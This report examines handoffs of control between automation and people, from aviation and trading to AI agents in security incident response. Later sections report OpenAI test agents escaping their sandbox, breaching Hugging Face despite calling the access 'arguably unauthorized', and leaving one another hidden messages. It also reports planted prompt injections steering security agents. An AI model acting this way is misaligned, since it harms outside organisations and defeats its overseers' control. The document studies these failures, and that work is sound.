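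### Boeing 737 MAX: control that kept going back

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes into its flight, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after leaving Addis Ababa, also killing everyone on board. According to Code7700, a website for pilots, in both cases a faulty sensor set off MCAS, a new automatic function that moves the aircraft's tail surfaces to push the nose down. Engineers intended MCAS for conditions that an ordinary airline pilot would never meet.

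On the Lion Air flight, the sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was wrong by 21 degrees, according to AVweb's *Lion Air*. MCAS therefore pushed the nose down in response to a danger that did not exist, and activated again when the pilots brought the nose back up. The pilots were flying by hand and had good reason to think they were in control, but MCAS repeatedly took some of that control from them. Several alerts and frequent radio calls distracted them further. Nobody had told them how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, according to PBS NewsHour's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* (2019).

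Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, in line with guidance from the US regulator. AirlineRatings reports that the Lion Air pilots took longer and that Boeing had not examined what would happen if MCAS repeatedly activated by mistake. Three seconds is close to the average takeover time for drivers who get a clear request to take over. The Lion Air pilots got no request, and one quick correction would not have been enough because the same fault kept triggering MCAS.

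A different crew had managed the same fault on the same aircraft the day before. They switched off the powered system that moves the tail surfaces and flew on by hand. This is good evidence that people could take over successfully, at least if they found the right switches. But AVweb says they didn't report the fault after landing, and the next crew knew nothing about it. DW's *Crashed Lion Air plane not airworthy*, written before the final report, says they did report it. Perhaps they reported some symptoms but not the movements of the tail.

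The Ethiopian crash shows that an override is of limited use if people can't do the job without the machine, even when they know about the function. After the first crash, Boeing had sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault. Ethiopia's preliminary investigation found that the crew switched off the powered system as instructed but then could not adjust the tail by hand. They apparently turned the power back on, and the nose-down movements resumed.

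Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide within a week of the second crash. Before it returned to service in the United States in late 2020, Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, activate only once per event, and never move the tail further than pilots could counteract with the control column. Pilots also had to train for the fault in a simulator. These changes shifted authority from MCAS to pilots but kept the function. The case is stronger evidence for limiting what a machine may do, and telling pilots about it, than for leaving everything to people.

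### Knight Capital: nobody ready to stop the machine

The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how a faulty update nearly ruined Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10 per cent of trading in US-listed shares. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the exchanges. On 1 August, customer orders reaching that server activated an old function that no longer detected when an order had been filled, so it kept buying or selling.

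In about 45 minutes, the server turned 212 small customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. The software had authority to send the orders only because it was connected to the exchanges.

Staff could have found the fault before trading opened at 9:30 a.m. From 8:01, Knight's system sent a group of employees 97 e-mails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

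Once trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Exceeding the limit did not stop further orders, and Knight eventually held unwanted positions worth about $6.65 billion. The monitoring screen didn't show the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff could not quickly tell where the positions were coming from.

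Technicians tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function on those servers too and made the problem worse. Their decision relied on a wrong diagnosis, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault. They would not have needed to know the cause to disconnect the system.

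The SEC found that Knight had no procedure for halting the system and no clear guidance on when to do so, though it did not find that anyone had forbidden staff to disconnect it. A lack of guidance can have an effect similar to a ban, because an employee who cuts off a major broker's orders may have to justify it if the alarm proves false. Disconnecting the system would also have interrupted genuine customer orders.

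Any of three remedies might have saved Knight most of the money: giving a named person the authority and the means to stop the system, writing a rule for when to stop it, or having software stop it at a set limit. The automatic stop would have been fastest. At the average rate of loss, five minutes spent deciding would have cost Knight about $50 million. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, so it knew how to build them. A stop set at the wrong limit could have interrupted service to customers on an ordinary busy day, but that would probably have cost much less than the loss Knight took.

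The SEC required Knight to hire an independent consultant to review how it installed software, enforced trading limits and responded to incidents. It also criticised Knight's response to a mistake in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight had fixed the system involved without checking whether others could also send mistaken orders.

### Waymo: too many questions at once

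On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and it waits for the answer with no time limit. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced this check early on as a precaution and that it had worked in smaller outages.

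Waymo's (2026) filing to California's utilities regulator describes how the check failed. Traffic lights began to go out around noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stayed stopped at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. The car drove on after more than 96 per cent of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026), a San Francisco transport agency's summary of a public hearing, says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That can't be right if only 829 were there, so the agency probably counted stops as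 cars.

Because of the delays, one Waymo car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. A 911 dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for emergency services, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars. That may be enough when cars ask for help at different times for unrelated reasons. In a blackout, hundreds of cars can have the same question within minutes. If requests arrive at a rate λ and staff answer them at a lower rate μ, the wait for a new request after time *t* is roughly

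wait = (λ − μ)*t* / μ

A small overload can produce long waits if nobody reduces the number of requests. In an invented example, 70 workers can answer 140 requests a minute but receive 150. After 55 minutes of this 7 per cent overload, 550 requests would be in the queue, and a new one would wait almost four minutes. A real queue would grow more slowly, because a waiting car doesn't make new requests, but waits could still become long.

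Waymo chose to give its cars more authority. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights don't need to request confirmation from remote staff. Waymo supports this change by citing the more than 7,000 dark junctions its cars crossed on the day of the outage. But it doesn't say how many of those crossings remote staff had confirmed, so the figure doesn't show how well the cars would have done alone.

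More staff could also have shortened the queue, though most of them would have little to do on an ordinary day. A clearer rule might have been enough. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so managers can act sooner. The company could also have given each car a time limit after which it would find somewhere safe to park. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

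Since July 2026, California law has required driverless car companies to let emergency services reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) asked Waymo for its procedures for major disruptions before approving a larger service area in August, according to the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

Waymo cars have caused traffic jams again since the blackout. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that they contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor asked for statewide standards. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company paused its service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets. A queue of requests may not have caused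 either incident. But permission to cross dark junctions is a narrow fix that doesn't help a car on a flooded street, and the SEC had criticised Knight for a similarly narrow one.

### The handoffs that nobody counts

Investigators can show how a handoff failed, but not how often similar handoffs succeed. Suppose they find that pilots in ten crashes received no explanation when the autopilot disconnected. If pilots who recovered had usually received one, that would be strong evidence for giving pilots better explanations. If they had not received one either, something else must explain why they recovered and the others crashed.

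Near misses can fill some of this gap, but often too late. On 31 January 2001, a trainee controller gave one of two Japan Airlines aircraft an order that conflicted with TCAS. Albright reports that the pilots saw each other and that the aircraft, carrying a total of 677 people, missed by about 35 feet. Japan's report recommended that ICAO give TCAS priority over controllers' orders, but according to MiGFlug it was published eleven days after the collision at Überlingen. The recovery on the Lion Air aircraft might never have become public if the next flight had landed safely.

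A useful dataset would include every handoff of a certain kind and record how much time was available, what the person or system taking over knew, and how the handoff ended. The BEA compared Air France 447 with other flights on which Airbus A330s and A340s had temporarily lost reliable airspeed readings in cruise. This is the right comparison because the crews faced a similar fault, but it can include only cases that investigators heard about. The 6,206 takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied come closer to a full count because they include ordinary driving, where most handoffs end without harm. We can learn little from them about rare emergencies or about software that has to hand over control of a power grid or a trading system.

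Waymo's filing comes closest to a count of good and bad handoffs during a single incident, but it omits the total number of requests and the number answered promptly. Some of the 1,593 stops were due to ordinary traffic, and Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received. The company normally treats such figures as confidential but released these voluntarily.

Other companies also keep these numbers private. US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless car companies about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often those staff step in, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Markey's office (2026) says he plans a bill with strict reporting requirements. To show how often handoffs fail, companies would have to report both the requests that staff answered in time and those that left a car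 blocking the road.

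## How well AI decides during cyber incidents

A security team makes several kinds of decisions during a cyberattack, and an AI system may be good at one and poor at another. The team first sorts real attacks from false alarms (triage). It may then disconnect a machine from the network, revoke credentials (the passwords and digital keys that give people and programs access) or shut down a whole service. Later, somebody has to decide when it is safe to restore what the team switched off. These decisions might compare as follows at the imaginary hospital.

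| Decision | Time budget | Who a mistake harms | How easily staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert as harmless | Minutes to hours | Nobody at first, everyone if the attack was real | Easily, but nobody has a reason to look again |
| Isolate one laptop | Seconds to minutes | One member of staff | Within minutes |
| Isolate a shared server | Seconds to minutes | Every ward that uses it | Within minutes, apart from any readings missed |
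| Revoke one person's credentials | Minutes | That person | Within an hour |
| Revoke all credentials | Hours | All staff, and programs that log in by themselves | Over days |
| Shut down patient records | Minutes to hours | All patients and staff | Within hours, but delayed treatment may do lasting harm |
| Restore a service | Hours to days | Everyone, if the intruder is still inside | With difficulty, because the intruder may have spread again |

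In *Security teams can give AI more room to act*, Gibson (2026) interviews Sasha Slankamenac of the technology company Dariel. Like Tomašev and colleagues, Slankamenac would give an AI less authority over actions that are hard to undo, and would forbid some entirely. Slankamenac would have managers decide in which processes an agent can act immediately, and accept that perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of its actions will be mistakes that someone has to reverse by hand.

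### How fast attackers move

CrowdStrike, a security vendor, reports that intruders take an average of 48 minutes to reach a second computer. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, published a timeline of a July 2026 attack on its own systems. The timeline covers only that attack, but in much more detail.

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology company noze, reports that an AI agent system took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. On the busiest day, Saturday 11 July, it took 7,677 actions, more than five a minute. By 19:53 UTC that day, it had full control of one machine. At 22:43, less than three hours later, a stolen credential gave it administrator rights over several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates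 the wider access to 12 July, so the interval may have been longer.

No person could approve a defensive step for every one of those actions, but nobody needs to, because cutting one network connection can stop thousands of them. Defenders need to act before the damage gets much worse, and here they had hours. The analyst at the imaginary hospital needed 21 minutes to deal with the records theft. A responder that fast, woken at 19:53, would have finished more than two hours before the intruder gained administrator rights.

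### What AI did at Hugging Face, and what people did

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that the company detected and analysed largely with AI of its own. The intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's processing machines, then collected credentials and moved through several clusters over a weekend. A language model sorts the signals from the company's security tools, and links between those signals revealed the intrusion.

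The later timeline is less favorable. Several security tools had produced signals, noze reports, but the alerts were not given a high enough priority, and nobody connected them while the attack was running. The two accounts are compatible if the links between signals emerged late, or if they emerged early but no one was alerted. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026) puts the agent's time in the company's system at about two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The weak point was therefore probably the handoff from the AI to a person. A hospital with an excellent detector could have the same problem if nobody reads weekend alerts until Monday.

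AI agents then went through a log of more than 17,000 events. They reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. It didn't run a human investigation in parallel for comparison, but the size of the log makes the estimate believable.

The analysis also affected which credentials people needed to revoke. The intruder had encoded its traffic, so a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets that a full decoding did. A team that revoked only the credentials found by the simple search would have left the intruder with many that still worked. Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew about and began replacing others as a precaution, which also protects against gaps in the AI's analysis.

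Commercial AI models refused to do this work because investigators had to submit real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also reported the refusals. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A refusal like this causes an unplanned handoff to people in the middle of an incident.

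People cut off the intruder's network access on Monday 13 July. The company also closed the vulnerable code paths, revoked credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. It describes none of these steps as an AI's decision. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, lists mass replacement of credentials, rebuilt infrastructure and AI-assisted reconstruction as the response that worked. The incident is good evidence that AI can help with detection and analysis, but it doesn't show whether an AI would have chosen the right machines to disconnect or the right time to disconnect them.

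### Sorting alerts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested AI triage in a simulated company modelled on Google's published infrastructure, with 26 types of attack. A language model read each alert and could close it as harmless. It removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it saw, but it also removed every alert for between 31 and 44 per cent of the attacks.

A filter that loses a third of the attacks can still help if analysts have time to read only a small share of the alerts. Suppose a hospital gets 1,000 alerts a week, 10 of them from real attacks, and its analysts can read 200. If they pick alerts at random, they will find two attacks on average. A filter with Canale's error rates would leave about 105 alerts, including about six attacks, and the analysts could read them all. The filter would make a hospital worse off if its analysts could read all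 1,000 alerts, or if it already had a good way of putting the most serious ones first.

Canale got better results by deciding beforehand which alerts the model could close. Each alert had a risk score from 0 to 1 based on the signals behind it. Alerts scoring 0.9 or more went straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if its confidence was at least 0.9. With Gemini 4 in this role, 80 per cent of the detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's conclusion, and the model erased none of the remaining 25. That result is still consistent with the model erasing up to 11 per cent of such attacks in the long run. In three new simulated companies, it erased four attacks.

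The complete system found 61 per cent of attacks in the first set of simulations, with 5.8 false alarms a day. Earlier stages of the system dropped the rest before the model could assess them. The system found only 17 per cent of attacks when nobody had tuned it for their type, which supports the concern about novel incidents that underlies the case for human approval. However, Canale did not test how many of those attacks human analysts would have found.

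An update can also make triage worse. Canale trained a small model further by rewarding correct verdicts. Before this training, the model closed 36 per cent of alerts from unfamiliar attacks. Afterwards it closed between 43 and 86 per cent, across six training runs. A team that had tested the earlier version would need to test the new one.

Methods that work in simulations may do worse at real security desks. Canale's simulated company logged everything, and the methods tested there did much worse on a real set of login records. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) found that only 9 of its 87 core studies used real data from a security desk or a system in operation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) likewise describes efficient and reliable first-line triage by AI agents as largely underexplored.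 For *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), researchers spent about fourteen months at a university's security desk, where analysts used an AI companion on live cases. Triage there depended on knowing the university's systems, users and recurring alerts as well as the formal procedures. An AI system without that local knowledge would probably do worse than its test scores suggest.

### Isolating the right machine and the wrong ones

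An AI can find the real threat and still do damage. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested four models on 40 simulated incidents each. In each incident, an attacker moved from a phishing email to stolen credentials and then towards stealing data, while the model read logs, emails and alerts. At any of 15 steps, the model could isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account. In the table below, the last column is the third column divided by the second.

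| Model | Incidents in which it acted | Incidents with a wrong action | Share with a wrong action when it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 33 | 83% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 37 | 26 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 30 | 23 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25 | 18 | 72% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks the most careful, with wrong actions in 18 incidents compared with 33 for GPT-5.2, mostly because it took no action in 15 incidents. When it did act, it made a mistake nearly as often as the other models, even though it waited until about the eleventh step, whereas GPT-5.2 acted at about the fourth.

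Every model identified the real threat when it acted, but also acted against machines, domains or users that were not involved in the attack. There were 0.42 to 0.44 wrong actions for each right one, so roughly three in ten were wrong. Slankamenac would accept only 1 or 2 per cent. In about half or more of the cases, the model had not first looked up trusted evidence about its target.

Newer models may do better, and Barnes's instructions listed every containment tool with examples, which may have encouraged their use. But every simulated incident contained a real attack. Most alerts on an ordinary day are false, so an agent that behaved the same way could be wrong more often.

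Even an inaccurate agent can be useful if its mistakes are cheap. Let *q* be the chance that the target really is infected, *B* the harm that isolating it would prevent and *H* the harm from isolating it by mistake. Isolating it is worthwhile on average if

*qB* > (1 − *q*)*H*

If *q* is 0.7, *B* must be more than 0.43 times *H*. For a laptop, *H* may be an hour of one person's work, so isolating it could be worthwhile even if *q* were 0.1, which would require *B* to be more than nine times *H*. For an intensive-care server, *H* could include a patient's death, and a 30 per cent chance of error would be far too high. The same agent could therefore reasonably have authority to isolate laptops but not intensive-care servers.

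### Attackers who write for the AI to read

An agent that investigates attacks has to read text that attackers wrote. Barnes planted instructions in the emails and logs, and counted them as successful if the agent acted on a machine name or web address that appeared only in the planted text. Crude commands to ignore the rules rarely worked, but text written to fit the situation worked in 15 to 25 per cent of cases, depending on the model.

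An attacker who can't break into the hospital's intensive-care server could use this to have the hospital's own AI disconnect it. Attackers can also use text to make an AI dismiss a real attack. Canale's attackers wrote cover stories into the fields they controlled, for example to make an attack look like routine work, and this led the model to erase more attacks. Letting the model close an alert only when it was very confident recovered about a third of the lost attacks, but attackers who adapted their stories still got through. When high-risk alerts also bypassed the model, attackers erased none of the seven attacks they tried to hide. That is encouraging, but with only seven attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 35 per cent.

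The hospital's limits, three servers an hour and never the intensive-care ones, would contain much of the harm if an attacker tricked the software into isolating servers by mistake. They would work best if the network equipment enforced them, because text planted to mislead the software wouldn't affect that equipment. But an attacker could provoke three false alarms to use up the hour's allowance, then start the real attack. Reaching the limit should therefore page a person and stop the software from isolating more servers.

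The software could also require evidence that the attacker can't easily fake, such as the network's own count of how much data left a machine. A log entry marking the machine as infected is much weaker evidence if the attacker controls the log.

### Repairing and restoring services

Researchers have tested AI agents more thoroughly on handling faults in online services than on responding to attacks, and the two involve similar decisions. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 problems in a working test system. Agents correctly diagnosed between about 40 and 72.6 per cent of the problems and repaired between about 40 and 78.5 per cent. They did much worse when the fault was in the operating system or hardware than when it was in the application.

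*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 20 tasks, with an hour for each. A repair had to last after a restart, preserve protected data and stay within the permitted scope. An agent that cleared a backlog by deleting customers' queued orders, for example, would fail.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on overlapping faults. About 60 faults arrived in an hour, with around six active at a time, and each lasted four to twelve minutes before the test removed it. The agents started work every two minutes and had to notice each fault from a stream of alerts.

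| Test | What counted as a repair | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| SREGym | The fault is gone and the service is healthy | 78.5% |
| Incident-Arena | The repair also lasts, stays in scope and preserves data | 64.3% |
| SRE-Marathon | The agent fixes the fault before it ends, while others are active | 2.4% |

The tests used different models and systems, so the stricter conditions explain only part of the fall. SRE-Marathon used cheaper models, and an agent that takes three minutes to notice a four-minute fault has almost no chance of repairing it. Even so, a simple rule-based program repaired the largest share of faults in that test, while the best AI agent repaired 2.3 per cent. Like people, AI agents can cope badly with many problems at once. One agent fully handled 16.7 per cent of faults in a run with five, 6.7 per cent in a run with ten and none in the full test, although those runs also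 differed in other ways.

An agent's failed repairs can be worse than doing nothing. In SRE-Marathon, users experienced about 50 per cent more disruption when one agent tried to repair faults than when nobody intervened in the same faults. Another agent reduced disruption by 23 per cent but completed no confirmed repair, so part of that improvement may be chance.

AI can diagnose an incident correctly and still choose an invalid recovery action. In a test called R2Act, cited by Fu and colleagues, this happened in between 39.5 and 62 per cent of correctly diagnosed incidents. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) gives two likely reasons in security work: language models propose steps that sound plausible but don't suit the situation, and they lose track of earlier findings during long incidents. In the only direct comparison with specialists here, also cited by Fu and colleagues,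 human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 per cent of problems, while the best automated system repaired 17.9 per cent.

After a break-in, a repair also has to remove whatever the intruder left behind. *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on copies of the disks from ten cloud machines after realistic attacks, asking each model to report what had happened and write a plan for fixing it. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, scoring 79 per cent for finding problems and 65.7 per cent for its plans, though it was also one of the three AI judges. It refused every attempt at one of the ten cases, so its averages cover the other nine.

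No model found and fixed everything on any machine. A typical plan stopped the malicious program and deleted its file, but did not replace the stolen credentials or check that the service still worked. The models scored 58.8 per cent on average for finding the mechanisms that let an intruder keep access after a restart, compared with 2.1 per cent for a conventional scan, so AI analysis is clearly worth having. But a hospital that reconnected a server because an AI had classified it as clean could let the intruder back in.

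People also restore services too early. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security team rebuilt an internal software service that AI agents had misused to reach the internet and leave one another messages. The company then resumed the tests the agents had been running, and by 8 July the agents had found new ways to do both. Another team had noticed some of this behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant it was.

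### Agents that go beyond their permission

Those agents were the intruders at Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and the models left their isolated test environment to look for answers elsewhere. One agent wrote in its recorded reasoning that the access to Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but carried on because the access might help with the task. Another hesitated to run code on a real company's system, but a third then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

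Some of the agents therefore understood the limits of their permission, so a clearer instruction might not have stopped them. OpenAI found that the agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. They also rarely gave up. Of the test tasks they discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a group that none of the company's models had ever solved. An agent told to restore a hospital service no matter what could face similar pressure, so it needs an acceptable way to report failure and return control to a person.

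Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI, which had the authority to stop the agents throughout, didn't know about the breach until a week later.

These models were doing offensive tests, so the incident doesn't show how often a defensive agent would do the same. But less dramatic oversteps are common. Fu and colleagues cite research in which coding agents with vague operating instructions exceeded their limits in 55.8 to 67.8 per cent of runs. In SRE-Marathon, no agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as opening protected secrets, but more than a third of one agent's actions affected services unrelated to the incident it was handling. A list of forbidden actions would not have prevented those, so the agent would also need credentials that work only on the services involved in the incident.

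### Which decisions to delegate

Security teams can already have AI collect logs, link alerts and reconstruct what an intruder did. This saves time, and the AI's mistakes do no direct harm until someone acts on them. Teams should test their models on real attack data before an incident and have one ready that they can run themselves, in case the usual model refuses a request.

During triage, AI can group and rank alerts without human approval. It should close only alerts below a risk level that people have set, and analysts should review a random sample of closed alerts to estimate how many attacks it misses. Serious alerts have to reach a person at any hour, including on weekends.

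An AI agent can reasonably be authorised in advance to isolate one laptop or suspend one account, because these actions are urgent, affect one person and are easy to reverse. Requiring approval each time would bring back the delay and the approval fatigue. Technical controls that the agent can't change should enforce the limits on what it may do. If it isolates a laptop by mistake, it should lose this authority until someone has reviewed the case, since one error may be a sign of more to come.

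Shutting down a service or revoking everyone's credentials should need human approval when there is time. When there isn't, a brief restriction, such as making files read-only, does less harm than either if the AI is wrong. Restoring a service should also need approval, because there is usually time and the agents' repairs and clean-up plans are too often incomplete. An AI can still prepare the plan and carry out the steps a person has approved.

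Before giving an agent any authority, a team can check whether it is accurate enough by recording what it would have done in each incident. The team would need to see about 150 correct proposals in a row to show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 2 per cent of the agent's decisions to isolate a machine are wrong. A hospital that isolates three machines a month would need about four years to collect that many, so it would have to pool results with other hospitals or stage its own attacks and false alarms.

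## Making a shift of authority visible and reversible

A hospital that lets an AI agent isolate machines needs to be able to revoke that authority and to repair whatever the agent did with it. It may be able to do only one of these. Suppose an agent authorized to quarantine infected files starts deleting healthy ones. The analyst notices and revokes its credentials within five seconds, but the deleted files are still gone. Some deletions may continue, because other machines may not yet have carried out commands the agent sent. Mirsky and colleagues list actions already underway among the things an agent must account for when control moves.

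Taking authority back only prevents future harm, so it helps most against an agent that makes many small mistakes. It does almost no good after one large, irreversible mistake, such as sending patients' records to a stranger.

### What it takes to undo an action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full. Whoever restores it must already have the access to do so alone. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Isolating a hospital server can meet the first two conditions if the software saves the network settings beforehand and the analyst can reapply them. It does not meet the third if an outside laboratory has tried to send a test result and given up.

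Undoing an action can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi reversed an agent's edits to small text files, some of which a colleague had changed since. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the colleague's changes. Merging the versions kept those changes if they were in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to sort out. A hospital that restored last night's copy of its patient records would lose every note doctors had written since, so the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more work undoing it can destroy.

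When an action can't be fully undone, people may have to settle for compensation, such as a refund for a mistaken payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint and compensating for anything that has already taken effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer had a way to undo effects outside the agent.

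*SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for security desks, lets its agent take only reversible actions, such as ending a live session, without approval. The agent must also write a reversal script for every action it proposes and attach it to the incident ticket, where the analyst can run it with one click. This saves the analyst from working out the reversal under pressure. But an agent that misunderstood the network when it acted may repeat the mistake in its script.

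A numerical score for reversibility can mislead too. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) lets software repair a fault by itself if this score is high enough:

score = 1 − (*B* / *B*ₘₐₓ) × (1 − *r*)

*B* is how much of the system the action affects, *B*ₘₐₓ is the largest *B* among the options in the current incident, and *r* is how easily people can undo that type of action. The researchers used 30 recovery records to set *r* at 0.9 for reverting a configuration and 0.1 for a restart. Suppose a restart affects two services. It scores 0.91 if another option would affect 20 services, but 0.10 if it is the only option. The restart is equally hard to undo in both cases, so a team using this score should replace *B*ₘₐₓ with a fixed limit.

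### One holder at a time

Student pilots learn a spoken routine to make sure that exactly one person is flying. The US aviation regulator (FAA) guidance *Positive Exchange of Flight Controls Program* (1995) describes three steps. The instructor says "You have the flight controls", the student answers "I have the flight controls", and the instructor repeats "You have the flight controls". The guidance also recommends a visual check. When returning control to the instructor, the student keeps flying until the instructor says "I have the flight controls".

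This order guards against moments when neither pilot is flying or both are. In an emergency, the instructor takes the controls without waiting for the full procedure and calmly says so. The FAA calls the procedure proven and mentions numerous accidents caused by confusion over who had control, but it gives no figures for how much the procedure helps. The pilots of Air France 447 twice exchanged control without the standard announcement, though an announcement alone would not have alerted them to the stall.

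Software can follow the same routine. The hospital's network could accept commands for each server from only one person or program at a time. The monitoring software would offer control of server 14 to an analyst, the analyst would reply "I have server 14", and the software would confirm and stop acting on the server. The software would keep control until the analyst replied. The offer should go to a named person, because six people who receive the same message may each assume that someone else has answered it.

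The network should also record the time of each handoff, the old and new holders, the trigger, what the authority covers and when it ends. Mirsky and colleagues recommend tracking responsibilities and unfinished commitments alongside the tasks in progress. An analyst taking over would then know, for example, that the software had scheduled a server to reconnect in ten minutes. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) also calls for auditable decision logs for military AI, so that commanders remain accountable. The current entry has to be on the screen, because a log read only afterwards does not help the person taking over.

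### Showing who is in control and why

Displays of who is in control help less than designers might expect. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers’ understanding*, Kim, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) showed each of 1,080 people one of 45 dashboard pictures from a car that was controlling its own speed and helping to steer. Changing how lanes, cars and steering wheels were drawn did not significantly affect whether people thought the car or the driver was in control, and their answers varied widely.

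Words worked better, at least for telling drivers what to do. With a picture of hands on a wheel and the text "Keep hands on steering wheel", 94.4 per cent of respondents understood that they had to keep their hands there. With the picture alone, 87.8 per cent did, and with neither, 82.5 per cent. They had all just read this rule in the survey's introduction, so even the lowest figure is probably higher than it would be among drivers who hadn't.

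Confusion also occurs on real roads. *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) studied 16 drivers on a highway in Gothenburg. Their car offered manual driving, automation that they had to supervise, and unsupervised automation that let them do something else. Some drivers switched off the supervised automation by accident, and some did not know which mode they were in after the unsupervised automation ended. This happened even though every driver tried two displays with sounds and messages designed to prevent it. *Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) attributes much of drivers' misuse of automation to what they already believed about it. Reducing the number of modes may therefore help more than improving how they are displayed.

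Displays that use more than one sense can also help. In the driving simulator study *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) compared a basic visual display with one that also used other senses to indicate the limits of the automation. The multisensory display made drivers more aware of which mode they were in, but the benefit depended on the situation.

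The best evidence on what remote operators want to see comes from a very small trial at sea. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) ran a real vessel five times with operators on shore. Every run used the same hazard, a flag warning of divers in the water, and the researchers raised the alert by hand. An AI model took about 30 seconds to choose one of several short, pre-checked paths, and the vessel began to follow it. The operator saw the choice and the reason for it, then took over with a joystick and docked the vessel.

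Operators needed the screen to show at all times who was in control. They found it hard to divide their attention between the map and the camera picture, preferred short explanations to dense text, and wanted to know when the system had last seen the hazard. Christensen and colleagues recommend showing a banner at each change of control and putting the most important information on the camera picture. These are reasonable design ideas, but the trial had five runs, one scenario and no other display for comparison, so it can't show that they make handoffs safer.

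### Sharing control during a handoff

A handoff can also be gradual, which gives the person time to get a feel for the task before taking sole control. In a car, for example, the driver and the automation can both turn the wheel, and each senses the other's force.

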